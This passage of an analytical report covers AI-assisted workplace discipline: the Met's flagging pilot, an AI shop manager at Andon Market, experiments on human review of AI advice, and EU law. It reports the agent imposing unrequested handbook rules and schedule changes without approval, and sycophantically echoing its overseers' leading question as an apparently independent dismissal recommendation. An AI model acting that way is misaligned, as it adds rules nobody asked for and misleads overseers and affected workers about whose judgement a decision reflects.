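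Deller's case went to an accelerated misconduct hearing, a procedure for cases in which the evidence is already strong. The force then dismissed him, and he will go on the College of Policing's barred list, which prevents him from serving in the police again.

Deller's case is much closer to what the Met means by automation supporting professional judgement. The software helped investigators find evidence of specific acts on a specific phone, and that evidence didn't depend on a risk score or a correlation. Deller had a hearing before the force imposed a penalty, whereas the 30 officers suspected of Freemasonry received their notices before the force had corroborated its suspicion. The officer accused of the more serious conduct therefore had the better procedural protection. Disciplinary systems normally reserve formal hearings for serious cases, but this means that a system producing hundreds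 of minor flags is used mostly in cases where the protections are weakest.

Deller's conduct predates Palantir's contract, so the operation could uncover behaviour from before the pilot began. This makes it more effective at catching people who have hidden misconduct, but an innocent officer may also have to explain a roster change from many months ago whose reason neither they nor their manager remembers.

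### How many officers the Met has cleared

As of early December, the Met does not appear to have published how many of the officers it flagged it later cleared. Neither the April statement nor Jukes's letter gives the number. When the extension was announced, the force said only that the pilot had generated cases that professional standards staff were pursuing. The number of notices and investigations doesn't measure the software's accuracy, because wrong flags would add to those totals too.

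To calculate the software's precision, the Met would need to publish how many people it flagged, how many flags investigators rejected before taking any action, and how the remaining cases ended. The Met would also need to report how many prevention notices it had withdrawn. If it never checks whether notices were justified, it will withdraw few even if many were wrong.

The inspectorate's July report gives a rough idea of how often the Met's allegations fail in general. At misconduct meetings, which deal with less serious allegations, the person in charge found 55% of cases "not proven", compared with 13% at misconduct hearings. The inspectorate suggested that those chairing the meetings may give too much weight to mitigating factors, so the officers in the 55% were not necessarily all innocent. But these cases had all been investigated first. If the 530 prevention notices had gone to meetings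 and failed at the same rate, about 290 of the recipients would have had no finding against them.

Since May 2024 the Met has usually not held a hearing for an officer who resigns during a gross misconduct investigation, and College of Policing records show 61 such cases. If a flagged officer resigns, the force may therefore never establish whether the flag was right. A fair count of correct flags would list these resignations separately, since an innocent officer may also resign to escape a long investigation.

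The totals could also hide differences between groups. The inspectorate found that professional standards staff did no formal, detailed analysis of whether their investigations and decisions disproportionately affected people with particular protected characteristics, such as race or disability. The force had completed only five of the 22 recommendations from its own 2023 review of the problem. A breakdown of the 530 notices by ethnicity and disability would be a useful start, particularly because the system counts sick leave and unproven complaints as warning signs.

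## Andon Market, where a language model recommended a dismissal

At Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, people raised a concern about a worker's lateness and a language model recommended dismissal. This was nearly the reverse of what happened at the Met, where software raised flags and people chose the consequences. The shop's owner, Andon Labs, announced on August 14, 2026 that, to its knowledge, this was the first time an AI boss had fired a human employee. Lateness is much easier to establish than a threat or a bad attitude, so the case is mostly about how the model and the people around it decided on a consequence.

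### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Labs is a startup that tests how well AI agents run real businesses. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, the company signed a three-year lease, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna picked the stock, set the opening hours and interviewed applicants by phone. It runs the shop through email, a phone line and security cameras. Andon Labs legally employs everyone who works there and guarantees their pay.

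Several models have filled the role named Luna. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) identifies the model as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, while The Next Web identifies it as Claude Sonnet 4.6. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows that by December the screen on the shop's counter displayed the name Claude Fable 5.2. The model that assesses a worker can therefore change while the boss's name stays the same.

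Luna handles much of the routine management of staff alone. *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's voice, lists changes to employees' schedules among the decisions that no human approved first. Claw Times, citing NBC News, reports that Luna also wrote stricter rules on phone use into the staff handbook after a camera image showed an employee using a phone during a slow hour. Lukas Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs, said it felt dystopian. Apparently no one had asked Luna to change the rules, whereas it had far more help with the dismissal.

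### From the handbook to the dismissal

Luna wrote the handbook six days before hiring the worker, according to TechFeed, which summarises an article in The Decoder. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal written warning, and repeated lateness after that could lead to dismissal. Luna later lost track of the handbook. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent that runs for months has to save notes and retrieve them when they are relevant. Luna tended to follow direct instructions but didn't look up rules that nobody had mentioned.

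The worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts and once opened the shop 68 minutes late when working alone. Luna formally recorded six of the late arrivals and let the other 11 pass.

The 17 late arrivals in the full record must have crossed the handbook's threshold, unless Luna had excused some of them. The shop opened on April 1, so they all fell within five 30-day periods, at least one of which must have contained four or more. The six in Luna's log could have been spread out with no more than two in any 30 days, so an investigator who relied on the log might have concluded that the worker was not yet due even a warning.

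*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes other problems. Luna approved a snack run on the company card and then forbade it, but the worker bought the snacks anyway. On another occasion, Luna told the worker to "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the shop.

*Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) reported the case for TIME, and two summaries of that article describe what happened. The shop's management logs show that the dismissal was not fully autonomous, according to *ШІ став керівником і вперше звільнив працівника*, from the Ukrainian outlet Texty. A member of Andon Labs' staff asked Luna to find and reread the forgotten rules. Luna did so, noticed the lateness and recommended a formal warning. The staff member then told Luna about previous conversations with the worker about lateness and asked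 it to "think about if this [employee] is really the right fit", as quoted by The Star. Luna then recommended dismissal. According to Nasha Niva's *AI Network First Self-Fires a Person*, Petersson admitted that this was a leading question that made clear which answer the lab expected.

People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Pirate Wires (2026) reports that Luna had advised giving the news in a conversation, which in practice meant that a person would give it. Luna then moved quickly to fill the vacancy, recommending a candidate who had missed the first interview and may not have been qualified.

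| Step | What happened | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days bring a written warning | Luna |
| Record | The log contains 6 of 17 late arrivals | Luna |
| Opening the case | A request to find the handbook and review the worker | Andon Labs |
| First recommendation | A formal warning | Luna |
| Further context | News of earlier conversations, and a question about fit | Andon Labs |
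| Second recommendation | Dismissal | Luna, after a leading question |
| Consequence | Review of the recommendation, then dismissal | Andon Labs |

Andon Labs chose when to open the case, which facts to add and when to stop asking. Luna first recommended a warning, but the lab kept asking until Luna recommended dismissal. If the lab had accepted the first answer, the worker would have received a warning letter.

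### Conflicting accounts of earlier warnings

Reports disagree about whether anyone had properly warned the worker before August. The Next Web reports that Luna had issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months. Pandey attributes a similar claim to Andon Labs in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*. But The Star reports that Luna routinely forgave the lateness, and employees quoted in TIME said it told staff not to worry about being late.

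Both descriptions could fit the same messages. A reader could take "Please try to be on time, but don't worry about today" as a warning or a reassurance, depending on which half they focus on. It is also unclear who had the earlier conversations. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that an Andon staff member told Luna about previous warnings. Luna may have given those warnings and lost track of them, as it had of its handbook, or people at the lab may have given them, in which case they were already doing part of the manager's job.

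The handbook put a formal written warning before dismissal. The Next Web describes the earlier warnings as falling short of contractual action, and Texty's summary calls them oral conversations. If that is right, Luna first recommended what its own policy called for, and the lab's intervention took the outcome one step further. But Andon Labs told reporters that the dismissal was consistent with store policy, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. The policy did allow dismissal for repeated lateness, and few managers would feel bound to start with a written warning after an employee had been late seventeen times. Californian employers can also generally dismiss staff without warning, so the lack of a written warning affects the fairness of the dismissal more than the lab's right to make it.

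The word "unexcused" is also open to dispute, because a worker whose manager says not to worry could reasonably believe that the manager has excused the lateness. A disciplinary meeting of the kind the Acas code requires in Britain would have let the worker make that argument. The worker at Andon Market remains unnamed, and the public account comes from the lab, its logs and the worker's colleagues.

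A meeting might also have revealed problems on Luna's side. The day after the shop opened, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. It later changed schedules without human approval. A careful investigator would therefore have checked whether the worker knew the correct start time for each shift. Confusion about start times could hardly explain all 17 late arrivals, but it might explain a few, and the handbook's threshold was only three.

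### How the question shaped the answer

The lab's second message to Luna mentioned the earlier conversations and asked about fit. A sensible adviser would take the earlier conversations into account, because most disciplinary policies treat someone who has ignored a warning more severely than someone who has never had one. The question about fit gave Luna no evidence about the worker, but it did indicate what answer the lab wanted. Because Luna received both together, it is unclear from the conversation which of them changed its recommendation.

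An invented case shows how to separate the effect of the facts from the effect of the manager's opinion. Suppose a manager tells a chatbot that Priya has been late four times this month and that the handbook prescribes a written warning after three. The chatbot recommends the warning. In a new chat, the manager repeats these facts and adds that two earlier talks with Priya made no difference, and the chatbot recommends a final warning. In a third chat, the manager gives all the same facts and adds, "Is she really right for this team?" If the chatbot now recommends dismissal, the manager's opinion caused the change, because everything else stayed the same.

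Language models often lean towards the answer a user seems to want, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Human subordinates do this too. If a boss wonders aloud whether an employee is the right fit, a deputy can usually tell which answer the boss wants. But the boss knows the deputy has taken a hint, and will probably not call the reply an independent assessment. A model gives a confident answer with reasons, and a manager who has forgotten how they phrased the question may mistake it for a second opinion.

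The written policy did have some effect on Luna, which went from doing nothing to recommending a warning once it had found the handbook. Models don't always respond to formal rules this way. A study by INSEAD, a business school, found that a formal duty to report misconduct barely changed models' advice about reporting it. Reporting a colleague is a different decision from dismissing one, but an employer that uses a model for either shouldn't assume that pasting in the handbook will make the model apply it. The employer can check by asking about the same conduct with and without the relevant clause and comparing the recommendations.

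### Replaying the case with other models

Andon Labs also replayed the scenario with other leading models. According to The Star, the lab said that the most advanced ones would have reached the same verdict, while weaker ones would have been more hesitant.

Better models may be better at recognising when a worker has had enough chances. Petersson thinks a human manager would have dismissed this worker much earlier, which would mean the weaker models made a mistake. But there is no agreed answer to whether the worker should have been dismissed, as there would be to whether the worker was late. A model that hesitated may have given more weight to the missing written warning, or it may have been unable to decide anything.

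The interpretation also depends on whether the models in the replay received the lab's leading question. If they did, those that recommended dismissal may have been better at inferring what the lab wanted. Agreement between models would then be weak evidence about the merits of the case, because their recommendations would not be independent.

A version of the replay could separate these explanations. The testers would give each model the same handbook, attendance record and history of warnings, then ask one of three questions: a neutral one about what the policy requires, the lab's question about fit, or one that leans the other way, perhaps whether the shop had given this person a fair chance. A model that judges by the facts should recommend much the same thing each time. The testers could also change details that shouldn't matter, such as the worker's name or age.

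They would need to run each version many times, because a model can give different answers to identical text. Suppose a model recommends dismissal in six runs out of ten and a warning in the other four. Whether the worker keeps the job then depends partly on luck, but a manager who asks once sees only a single, well-argued answer. A manager who dislikes that answer can ask again, and one who wants a dismissal has about a 94% chance of getting that recommendation at least once in three tries.

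The replay matters in practice even if the lab's interpretation is right. If more advanced models are readier to recommend dismissal, an employer could make its workplace stricter just by accepting a software upgrade, without changing the handbook or telling the staff. Andon Market has since upgraded Luna's model, and its remaining workers may find that lateness is no longer tolerated. An employer could guard against this by running past cases through the new model before switching and reviewing every case where the recommended consequence differs.

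### Managers who ask a chatbot about a dismissal

Few employers have an AI shop manager, but many have managers with access to ChatGPT. Some of these managers already let it make decisions about their staff without human input, according to the June 2025 survey described earlier. Fortune (2025) observed that companies talked a lot about how employees should use language models, but far fewer had created coherent training and guidelines.

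The survey is weak evidence about how often a chatbot changes the outcome. It relied on managers' descriptions of their own behaviour. Consulting AI about a dismissal could mean asking whether to dismiss someone, or asking for a politer version of a letter already written. Some managers may be embarrassed to admit that they let software decide, while others may say it decided when they had kept asking until it gave the answer they had in mind. These cases are hard to tell apart from questionnaire answers, because the difference lies in what the manager typed.

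At Andon Market the logs preserved the question, and the lab disclosed it, writing in its own post that Luna "needed a nudge from us" to reach a decision. A manager's chat with a model may never enter the personnel file, particularly if the manager used a private account. The person who hears an appeal then sees a well-reasoned case for dismissal without knowing that it began with a leading question. An employer could require managers who consult a model about discipline to use a company account and attach the whole conversation to the file. Archives such as Mimecast's already hold some of these conversations, so some companies only need to look them up.

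A stricter employer might follow Jacqueline Schafer's advice and bar managers from asking a language model for a recommendation. This would be hard to enforce, since managers can ask on their own phones. Keeping the conversation on file at least gives managers a reason to word their questions fairly.

### A lenient boss or a dependent review

Petersson emphasised Luna's leniency. He said the experiment did not show that an AI boss would be more ruthless or worse for the employee, because a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. One of the shop's employees supported the claim of leniency, telling Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had and calling the manager "a damn near non-entity".

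But much of the leniency came from a failure of memory. Luna let most of the 17 late arrivals go while the rule was missing from its working memory, which is closer to not supervising than to knowingly giving someone another chance. Its recommendation of only a warning after it found the handbook is better evidence of leniency, though the handbook prescribed a warning anyway. Luna also rewrote the handbook because someone looked at a phone in a quiet hour, so it wasn't consistently relaxed, and an employee would struggle to predict how strict it would be.

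Even a lenient AI boss may be unpleasant to work for. Felix Carson, another employee, confirmed to TIME that Luna was a soft manager, but he said that working under it made him sick and that he stayed because he needed a job.

Contrary to the lab's headline, Barmann writes that humans seem to have led Luna to the dismissal. On this reading, the human review provided little protection, because the people at Andon Labs who approved the recommendation had also opened the case and signalled the answer they expected. Experiments on human oversight mostly test whether people defer too readily to a model's recommendation. Here the model may have deferred to the people, then returned their view to them as what looked like its own recommendation.

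The second reading explains more convincingly how the decision was made, although the first may be right about the result. The people at the lab clearly had the authority to reject a recommendation, because they did not accept Luna's first one, and they used that authority to get a harsher outcome. A worker with 17 late arrivals might well have lost the job under any manager, and Petersson said the lab would have stepped in if the decision had been illegal or unethical. But a review that would catch only illegal or unethical decisions leaves many doubtful ones in place, including the choice between a final chance and dismissal.

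Andon Labs could easily have arranged a more independent review. Someone who had not questioned Luna could have read the handbook and the full attendance record, heard the worker's explanation and written down a decision before seeing Luna's recommendation. Any disagreement would have made the experiment more interesting, and a match would have given the lab better grounds for saying that the model's judgement was sound.

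The lab's publicity makes its own part in the dismissal easy to overlook. It tweeted that "an AI boss has fired a human employee", and many headlines were similar. Barmann suspects that the shop exists mainly to promote the startup, and a first firing by AI attracts more attention than a small company letting someone go for lateness. Algorithms had already dismissed many workers, as Nasha Niva's summary notes, so the claim to be first is narrower than it sounds. The new element seems to be a large language model acting as the worker's manager and giving its reasons in words. Andon Labs did give its own account of the nudge, which is one of the main reasons anyone can question the headline.

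### "For now"

Fortune (2026) reports that when Andon Labs launched the shop, it promised that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", but added, "For now". The qualification reflects doubt at the lab about whether people can stay involved in such decisions. Petersson expects AI to run some companies completely and to employ people. He also believes that developers are increasingly training models to pursue goals ruthlessly. He told Inc. that if such models are allowed to dismiss people, "maybe this is a future humans don't want to live in".

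The shop's balance fell from $100,000 to $61,186 in five months, and TIME attributed part of the loss to Luna's soft management and poor commercial sense. Andon Labs can afford the loss because its business is studying how agents fail. Losses like this would push an ordinary retailer to prefer a model that notices the second late arrival and acts without reminders.

Such a retailer would also have less reason to pay for the review. Andon Labs employs people to watch one agent manage a handful of staff. A chain with 500 shops would buy AI managers largely to avoid employing 500 human ones, so a single HR officer might receive recommendations from every shop. If each shop produced one disciplinary case a week and the officer spent a 40-hour week reviewing them, each case would get less than five minutes. In that time the officer could read Luna's conclusion, but not discover that 11 late arrivals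 are missing from the log or ask the worker about the rota.

Luna needed a person to notice the problem, so someone at the lab knew about the case before Luna recommended anything. A more capable agent would find the handbook itself, count every late arrival and send the officer a finished recommendation. This would remove one source of bias, because no one would need to ask a leading question, but the officer would know only what the agent included.

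## Experiments on whether human reviewers correct a model

To test whether people catch a model's mistakes, researchers ask them to make decisions with an AI's recommendations, some of which are deliberately wrong or biased. Most of these experiments involve hiring, lending or criminal justice, not workplace discipline. In some, people copy bad recommendations almost exactly, while in others they reject most of the bad advice but still do worse than they would have without it.

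### Judging guilt before or after seeing the AI's view

In the experiments closest to a disciplinary case, people judged guilt. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, 2024) told participants that an AI would help them assess defendants, but had made up the AI's assessments themselves.

In the first experiment, 150 Spanish participants each read three criminal cases. Each case came with seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. The AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low, and in the last case its rating contradicted the witnesses. About half the participants saw the rating first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement. The rest judged first, then saw the rating and confirmed or changed it.

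When the AI was wrong, 66% of those who judged first got the case right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen its rating. Once the people who had judged first saw the wrong rating, only 43% gave the right answer, compared with 34% of the other group at the same step, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

Only 25 of the 150 participants ended up agreeing with the AI's mistake, while 67 settled on a "medium" probability of guilt, even though the witnesses all supported the same conclusion. Similarly, in a disciplinary case, an investigator who thinks a message was harmless could see a high-severity label, lose confidence and send a coaching note as a compromise. The employee would then have a mark on file because of a flag the investigator never really believed.

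In the second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers reviewed nine cases with clearer evidence, and the AI made three errors. Participants gave their own judgements on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 meant a high probability of guilt.

| Witness statements | AI's rating | Average guilt score, judging first | Average guilt score, seeing the AI first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed to innocence | Wrong | 18.1 | 28.2 |
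| Pointed to guilt | Wrong | 79.8 | 70.8 |
| Pointed to innocence | Right | 18.9 | 16.9 |
| Pointed to guilt | Right | 77.8 | 81.3 |

Wrong AI ratings pulled people's scores 9 or 10 points in the wrong direction. Correct ratings improved the scores by only 2 to 3.5 points, a change that wasn't statistically significant. If these averages hold, showing people the AI's rating first would make them more accurate overall only when the rating is wrong in fewer than about 22% of cases. When breaches are rare, an AI can be wrong in most of the cases it flags.

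Agudo and colleagues suggest that *anchoring*, the tendency to start from the first figure or opinion one receives and adjust too little, plays a role. This fits the results for people who saw the AI's rating first, but it doesn't fully explain why a wrong rating also worsened the judgements of people who had already reached their own view. Evidently, a late second opinion can also unsettle a sound judgement.

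### CV screening with a biased AI

People followed the AI much more closely in a hiring experiment. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people in the US screen CVs for jobs ranging from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates. Four candidates had similar qualifications, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to pick two people from one group and one from the other, so their choices showed which group they favoured.

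Participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates when they had no AI or an unbiased one. When the AI recommended only white or only non-white candidates for a high-status job, participants favoured the recommended group about 90% of the time. The researchers also tested a milder bias, based on how real language models had ranked similar CVs. For high-status jobs, this AI favoured white candidates about 74% of the time, and participants did so 75% of the time.

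Doubting the AI didn't reliably protect people from its influence. When the AI recommended only non-white candidates for high-status jobs, even participants who rated its recommendations as poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates than they were without AI. Hiring experience made no significant difference.

The four qualified candidates in this experiment were about equally good, so following the AI's recommendation was an easy way to break a tie without choosing a much worse candidate. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would follow an AI against clear evidence. But the evidence in disciplinary cases can also be ambiguous. A message such as "you're finished" may be a threat or a joke, and if the rest of the chat doesn't make clear which, the reviewer could rely on the AI's label.

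The published figures may also make the participants look more attentive than a real group of reviewers. Wilson and colleagues excluded the 345 of 2,300 rounds (15%) in which someone chose the unqualified candidate, because that choice suggested the person wasn't paying attention. An employer would have no such check, so the decisions of equally inattentive reviewers would take effect.

### Following the AI when it agrees with you

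In other experiments, reviewers were much more willing to ignore AI. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. If each decision was a choice between two people, someone who ignored the AI would have agreed with it about half the time.

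The European Commission's researchers have described this result in two ways. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that the overseers largely ignored the AI, in line with their own discriminatory preferences, such as a belief that some nationalities are more reliable. EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that the overseers were just as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one, and concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination. Both descriptions can be true, because overseers can reject a lot of advice without being good at telling which advice to reject.

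In *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), an experiment with a realistic mock system for predicting crime, Dutch police officers also trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Researchers call this pattern *selective adherence*. As a result, an experienced officer may reject a faulty recommendation, but a fair system may do little to correct an officer's prejudice. Agudo and colleagues describe a related experiment by Green and Chen, in which people followed an algorithm more readily when it rated a Black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk.

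Suppose software flags two employees for the same odd pattern of expense claims, and the investigator likes one of them. She dismisses his flag as a quirk of the system and upholds his colleague's. She has used the software only to confirm what she already thought of them, although her 50% rejection rate would suggest that she checks its work. An employer could test for this bias by giving reviewers invented cases that differ only in the employee's name or reputation.

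### Workload, rare breaches and blame

Real reviewers also have too little time to examine the evidence properly. Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan and co-authored the experiment on defendants' race, says human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (Hindi, 2025, in *Green*). Investigators who are short of time will tend to rely on whatever is quickest to read, usually the score or the summary.

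*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) estimates how many people a large platform would need to review posts properly. In its simulation, software ranked tweets by how hateful they seemed and how much attention they were getting, and moderators started at the top. About 1,000 moderators could prevent much of the exposure to hateful tweets in German. Arabic needed at least ten times as many for a similar result, partly because there were more tweets and partly because the software's ability to detect hate differed between the languages. An employer that assigns reviewers by the number of messages alone could therefore review some languages much less well than others.

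The share of flags that are correct also matters. In the experiments by Agudo and colleagues, the AI was right two-thirds of the time, so participants had some reason to trust it. A reviewer of rare misconduct may instead stop trusting the flags, as Axelsson feared, and get into the habit of clearing everything. If the employer then buys a much better detector, that habit becomes more dangerous to victims of misconduct. Over time, reviewers may come to trust the new tool and uphold its remaining mistakes. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) tells its participants that a very good system's errors are difficult to detect.

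Reviewers may not know how often the software is right. Agudo and colleagues cite figures for RisCanvi, a system used in Catalan prisons to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. Officials disagree with it 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the inmates it classifies as high risk go on to reoffend. An 18% risk may justify precautions, so officials who accept the classification aren't necessarily wrong when an inmate doesn't reoffend. But the system doesn't display the 18% figure, so an official could easily take "high risk" to mean that reoffending is likely.

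Even a careful, well-informed reviewer may uphold too many flags if clearing a real breach would hurt their career more than upholding a false flag. Suppose a reviewer thinks a flag has probability *p* of being a real breach. Clearing a real breach would bring the reviewer a penalty of *M*, in blame or a lost bonus, and upholding a false flag would bring a penalty of *W*. The expected penalty is *pM* for clearing the flag and (1 − *p*)*W* for upholding it, so upholding is safer for the reviewer whenever *p* is greater than *W* / (*W* + *M*).

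If reviewers are penalized nine times as heavily for missing a breach as for wrongly upholding a flag, their best strategy is to uphold any flag with more than a 10% chance of being right. Up to nine innocent employees could then face a finding for every guilty one. To make reviewers wait for 90% confidence, the employer would have to penalize a wrongly upheld flag nine times as heavily as a missed breach. It could start by marking reviewers down when their findings are overturned on appeal. A low threshold does less harm if reviewers only refer cases for investigation, as long as the investigator doesn't treat the referral as proof.

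### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green argues that governments have relied on human oversight without checking whether people can do it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies and identifies two flaws. People are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. The promise of oversight also makes faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable, and lets vendors and agencies shift the blame for harm to the person who was supposed to catch the error.

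Green would instead require an agency, before using an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case. The Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021) describes an article in which Green extends the criticism to companies and warns that even "meaningful" human involvement is not a remedy for harm from algorithms.

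Some evidence supports the claim that having a human reviewer makes people more comfortable with AI than they should be. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) cites research suggesting that adding a human reviewer increases the use of AI but may reduce accuracy. The Met replied to the Police Federation that people make the decisions, which also fits Green's description.

One reply to Green is that oversight sometimes works. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an article by researchers, points out that child welfare staff have corrected erroneous algorithmic advice and that ordinary users often spot chatbots' errors. In an experiment by the same researchers, however, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The researchers conclude that regulators should keep human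 oversight and require that it be tested.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that an effective overseer needs enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant information, self-control, and suitable intentions. Great Point's reviewers could see the flagged emails and apparently had the power to escalate them, but marked every one as compliant. The people in charge at Andon Market had the power to reject a recommendation, but apparently already wanted the dismissal that Luna then recommended. Giving either group more authority would not have helped.

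Removing the reviewer isn't clearly better either, and Green doesn't propose it. The hate speech study found that, in every language studied, software acting alone would either remove a lot of innocent content or miss much of the hate speech. An employer that removed the reviewer could end up sending automatic warnings to people who had done nothing wrong.

These replies answer a stronger claim than Green's argument needs, because reviewers can catch many errors and still give an employer an excuse to keep a detector that makes far too many. Green and the researchers who want tests agree that an employer should have to show that its reviewers catch mistakes before it presents human review as a safeguard.

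### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Asking reviewers to judge before they see the software's view has the best support. Agudo and colleagues' own results support it, and they report that it also reduced errors in an experiment on estimating the carbohydrates in meals. They add that Green and Chen's participants predicted defendants' behaviour most accurately when they judged both before and after seeing the algorithm's assessment. But in the experiments on guilt, the benefit disappeared once participants saw the AI's mistake and could revise their answers. The employer should therefore record the first judgement and have someone else resolve any disagreement, which is close to what Agudo and colleagues recommend.

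It is harder to get an independent first judgement about flagged messages than about defendants, because an investigator who opens a queue of flagged messages already knows that the software marked each one as suspicious. The employer would have to mix in some unflagged messages without telling the investigator which are which. The investigator would then read more messages from innocent people, so the method is easier to defend if the sample is small or the messages are invented.

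Recording a reviewer's judgement before they see the software's also lets an employer measure the software's influence. For this reason, workers in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) make a choice, see the AI's recommendation and then make a final choice. If they saw the recommendation first and agreed with it, nobody could tell whether it had influenced them.

The evidence for hiding severity labels is less direct. The "high" and "low" ratings in the guilt experiments were much like severity labels, and people judged the misleading cases better without them. In the first experiment, though, 63% of people who had seen a correct rating got both of the relevant cases right, compared with 35% of those who hadn't. The larger second experiment found no significant benefit from correct ratings. An employer with imprecise software would probably gain by hiding the labels until the reviewer has decided.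 It would also need to shuffle each batch of flags, because a list ordered by severity reveals the labels.

An employer could add known false flags to the review queue to see how often reviewers uphold them. None of the experiments on guilt, hiring or policing tested whether this improves reviewers' judgement. It is more promising as a way to measure their judgement, provided the employer also adds some real breaches. Otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by clearing every flag. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that a test must measure whether people leave correct output alone as well as whether they catch errors.

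The test needs many cases, because a reviewer who correctly clears all 20 planted false flags could still have a true error rate of up to about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 1%, the reviewer would have to clear about 300 without a mistake. Few employers could test each reviewer that thoroughly, but they could pool results across a team. The cases should be invented or long closed, so that the test doesn't put a real employee under suspicion.

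A second reviewer can help a great deal if the two people make different mistakes. If each upholds 5% of false flags and their errors are independent, both will uphold only 0.25%. In practice their errors may not be independent, because they may read the same misleading summary or the second may know what the first decided. Requiring both to uphold a flag also lets more real breaches through. Agudo and colleagues recommend a third party to settle disagreements between a person and an AI, but their experiments didn't include one. Green thinks a supervisor's approval is worth testing.

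Under RisCanvi's procedure, an official who changes the system's rating needs another person to validate the change, so disagreeing with the system takes more effort than agreeing. An employer that mainly wants to protect innocent staff should instead require a second signature to uphold a flag. To protect victims of misconduct as well, it could have someone reread a sample of the flags that reviewers cleared.

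Written reasons have a similar problem. Green thinks requiring them is worth testing, and they would at least give an appeal manager something to examine. But if reviewers have to write a paragraph only when they reject a flag, busy ones will reject fewer. Reviewers should write reasons for both outcomes, and do so before they read the AI's summary, since otherwise they may paraphrase it. A short answer to "What innocent explanation did you check?" would be harder to copy from the software than a general statement that the message broke policy.

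Two experiments suggest that giving reviewers the software's reasons may not help them correct it. Explanations had no effect on Dutch police officers' trust in the recommendations they received. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes another experiment, in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. Links to the original messages may still be useful, because a reviewer can check the messages directly.

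Training reviewers about their own prejudices has weak support so far. Wilson and colleagues had some participants take a test of unconscious racial associations before screening CVs. The test seemed to shift some choices away from racial stereotypes by about 13%, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant.

### From simulated tasks to a disciplinary case

The results on guilt probably apply best to disciplinary cases, where reviewers also weigh evidence about what a person did. Most participants were laypeople, though Agudo and colleagues cite earlier research in which laypeople and professionals behaved similarly. The Dutch police study and Gaudeul's experiment did use professionals, and their results give little reason to think that experience alone solves the problem.

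The hiring results apply less directly to misconduct investigations. Wilson's participants had to choose three candidates regardless of quality, while an investigator can clear everyone. Choosing one good candidate over another also differs from deciding that somebody threatened a colleague. The 90% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often investigators would uphold false flags. It is better evidence about close decisions, such as whether a sarcastic message was harassment or which of two similar cases deserves a final warning.

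A real investigator also has more at stake than an online volunteer who will never meet the defendant. Investigators may review a flag more carefully because an employee's job depends on their decision, or they may uphold a doubtful flag to protect their own jobs. Experiments in which decisions have no consequences can't show which effect is stronger, and that probably differs between a brokerage that fears a fine and a shop that can't find staff.

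The most important difference is that participants in the guilt experiments had only the text, while an investigator can ask the employee what happened. In the invented case of Dana's message to Ravi, only a conversation with a colleague revealed the joke. The experiments may therefore underestimate how well investigators do when they make such enquiries. They are a better guide to reviewers who decide from the screen alone, such as one who sends a warning notice without leaving the queue.

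## Court rulings on when a human's part in a decision is real

Under European data protection law, a dismissal can be unlawful if no person took a real part in the decision, even if the employee was guilty. This is more basic than what the experiments tested, which was how well reviewers catch a model's mistakes. The main rulings concern drivers and borrowers, not office staff. But in the drivers' cases, as in many disciplinary cases now, software flagged possible misconduct and employees were supposed to check it.

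### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Dismissal clearly has a legal effect, because it ends a contract. An automatic reminder about respectful language probably has neither kind of effect, and a final warning is harder to classify. The regulation's preamble refers to software that analyses someone's performance at work, reliability or behaviour, which covers much of what misconduct tools do.

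In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) called Article 22 a prohibition in principle, so an employer can breach it even if the employee never objects. The CJEU's interpretations of EU law bind national courts.

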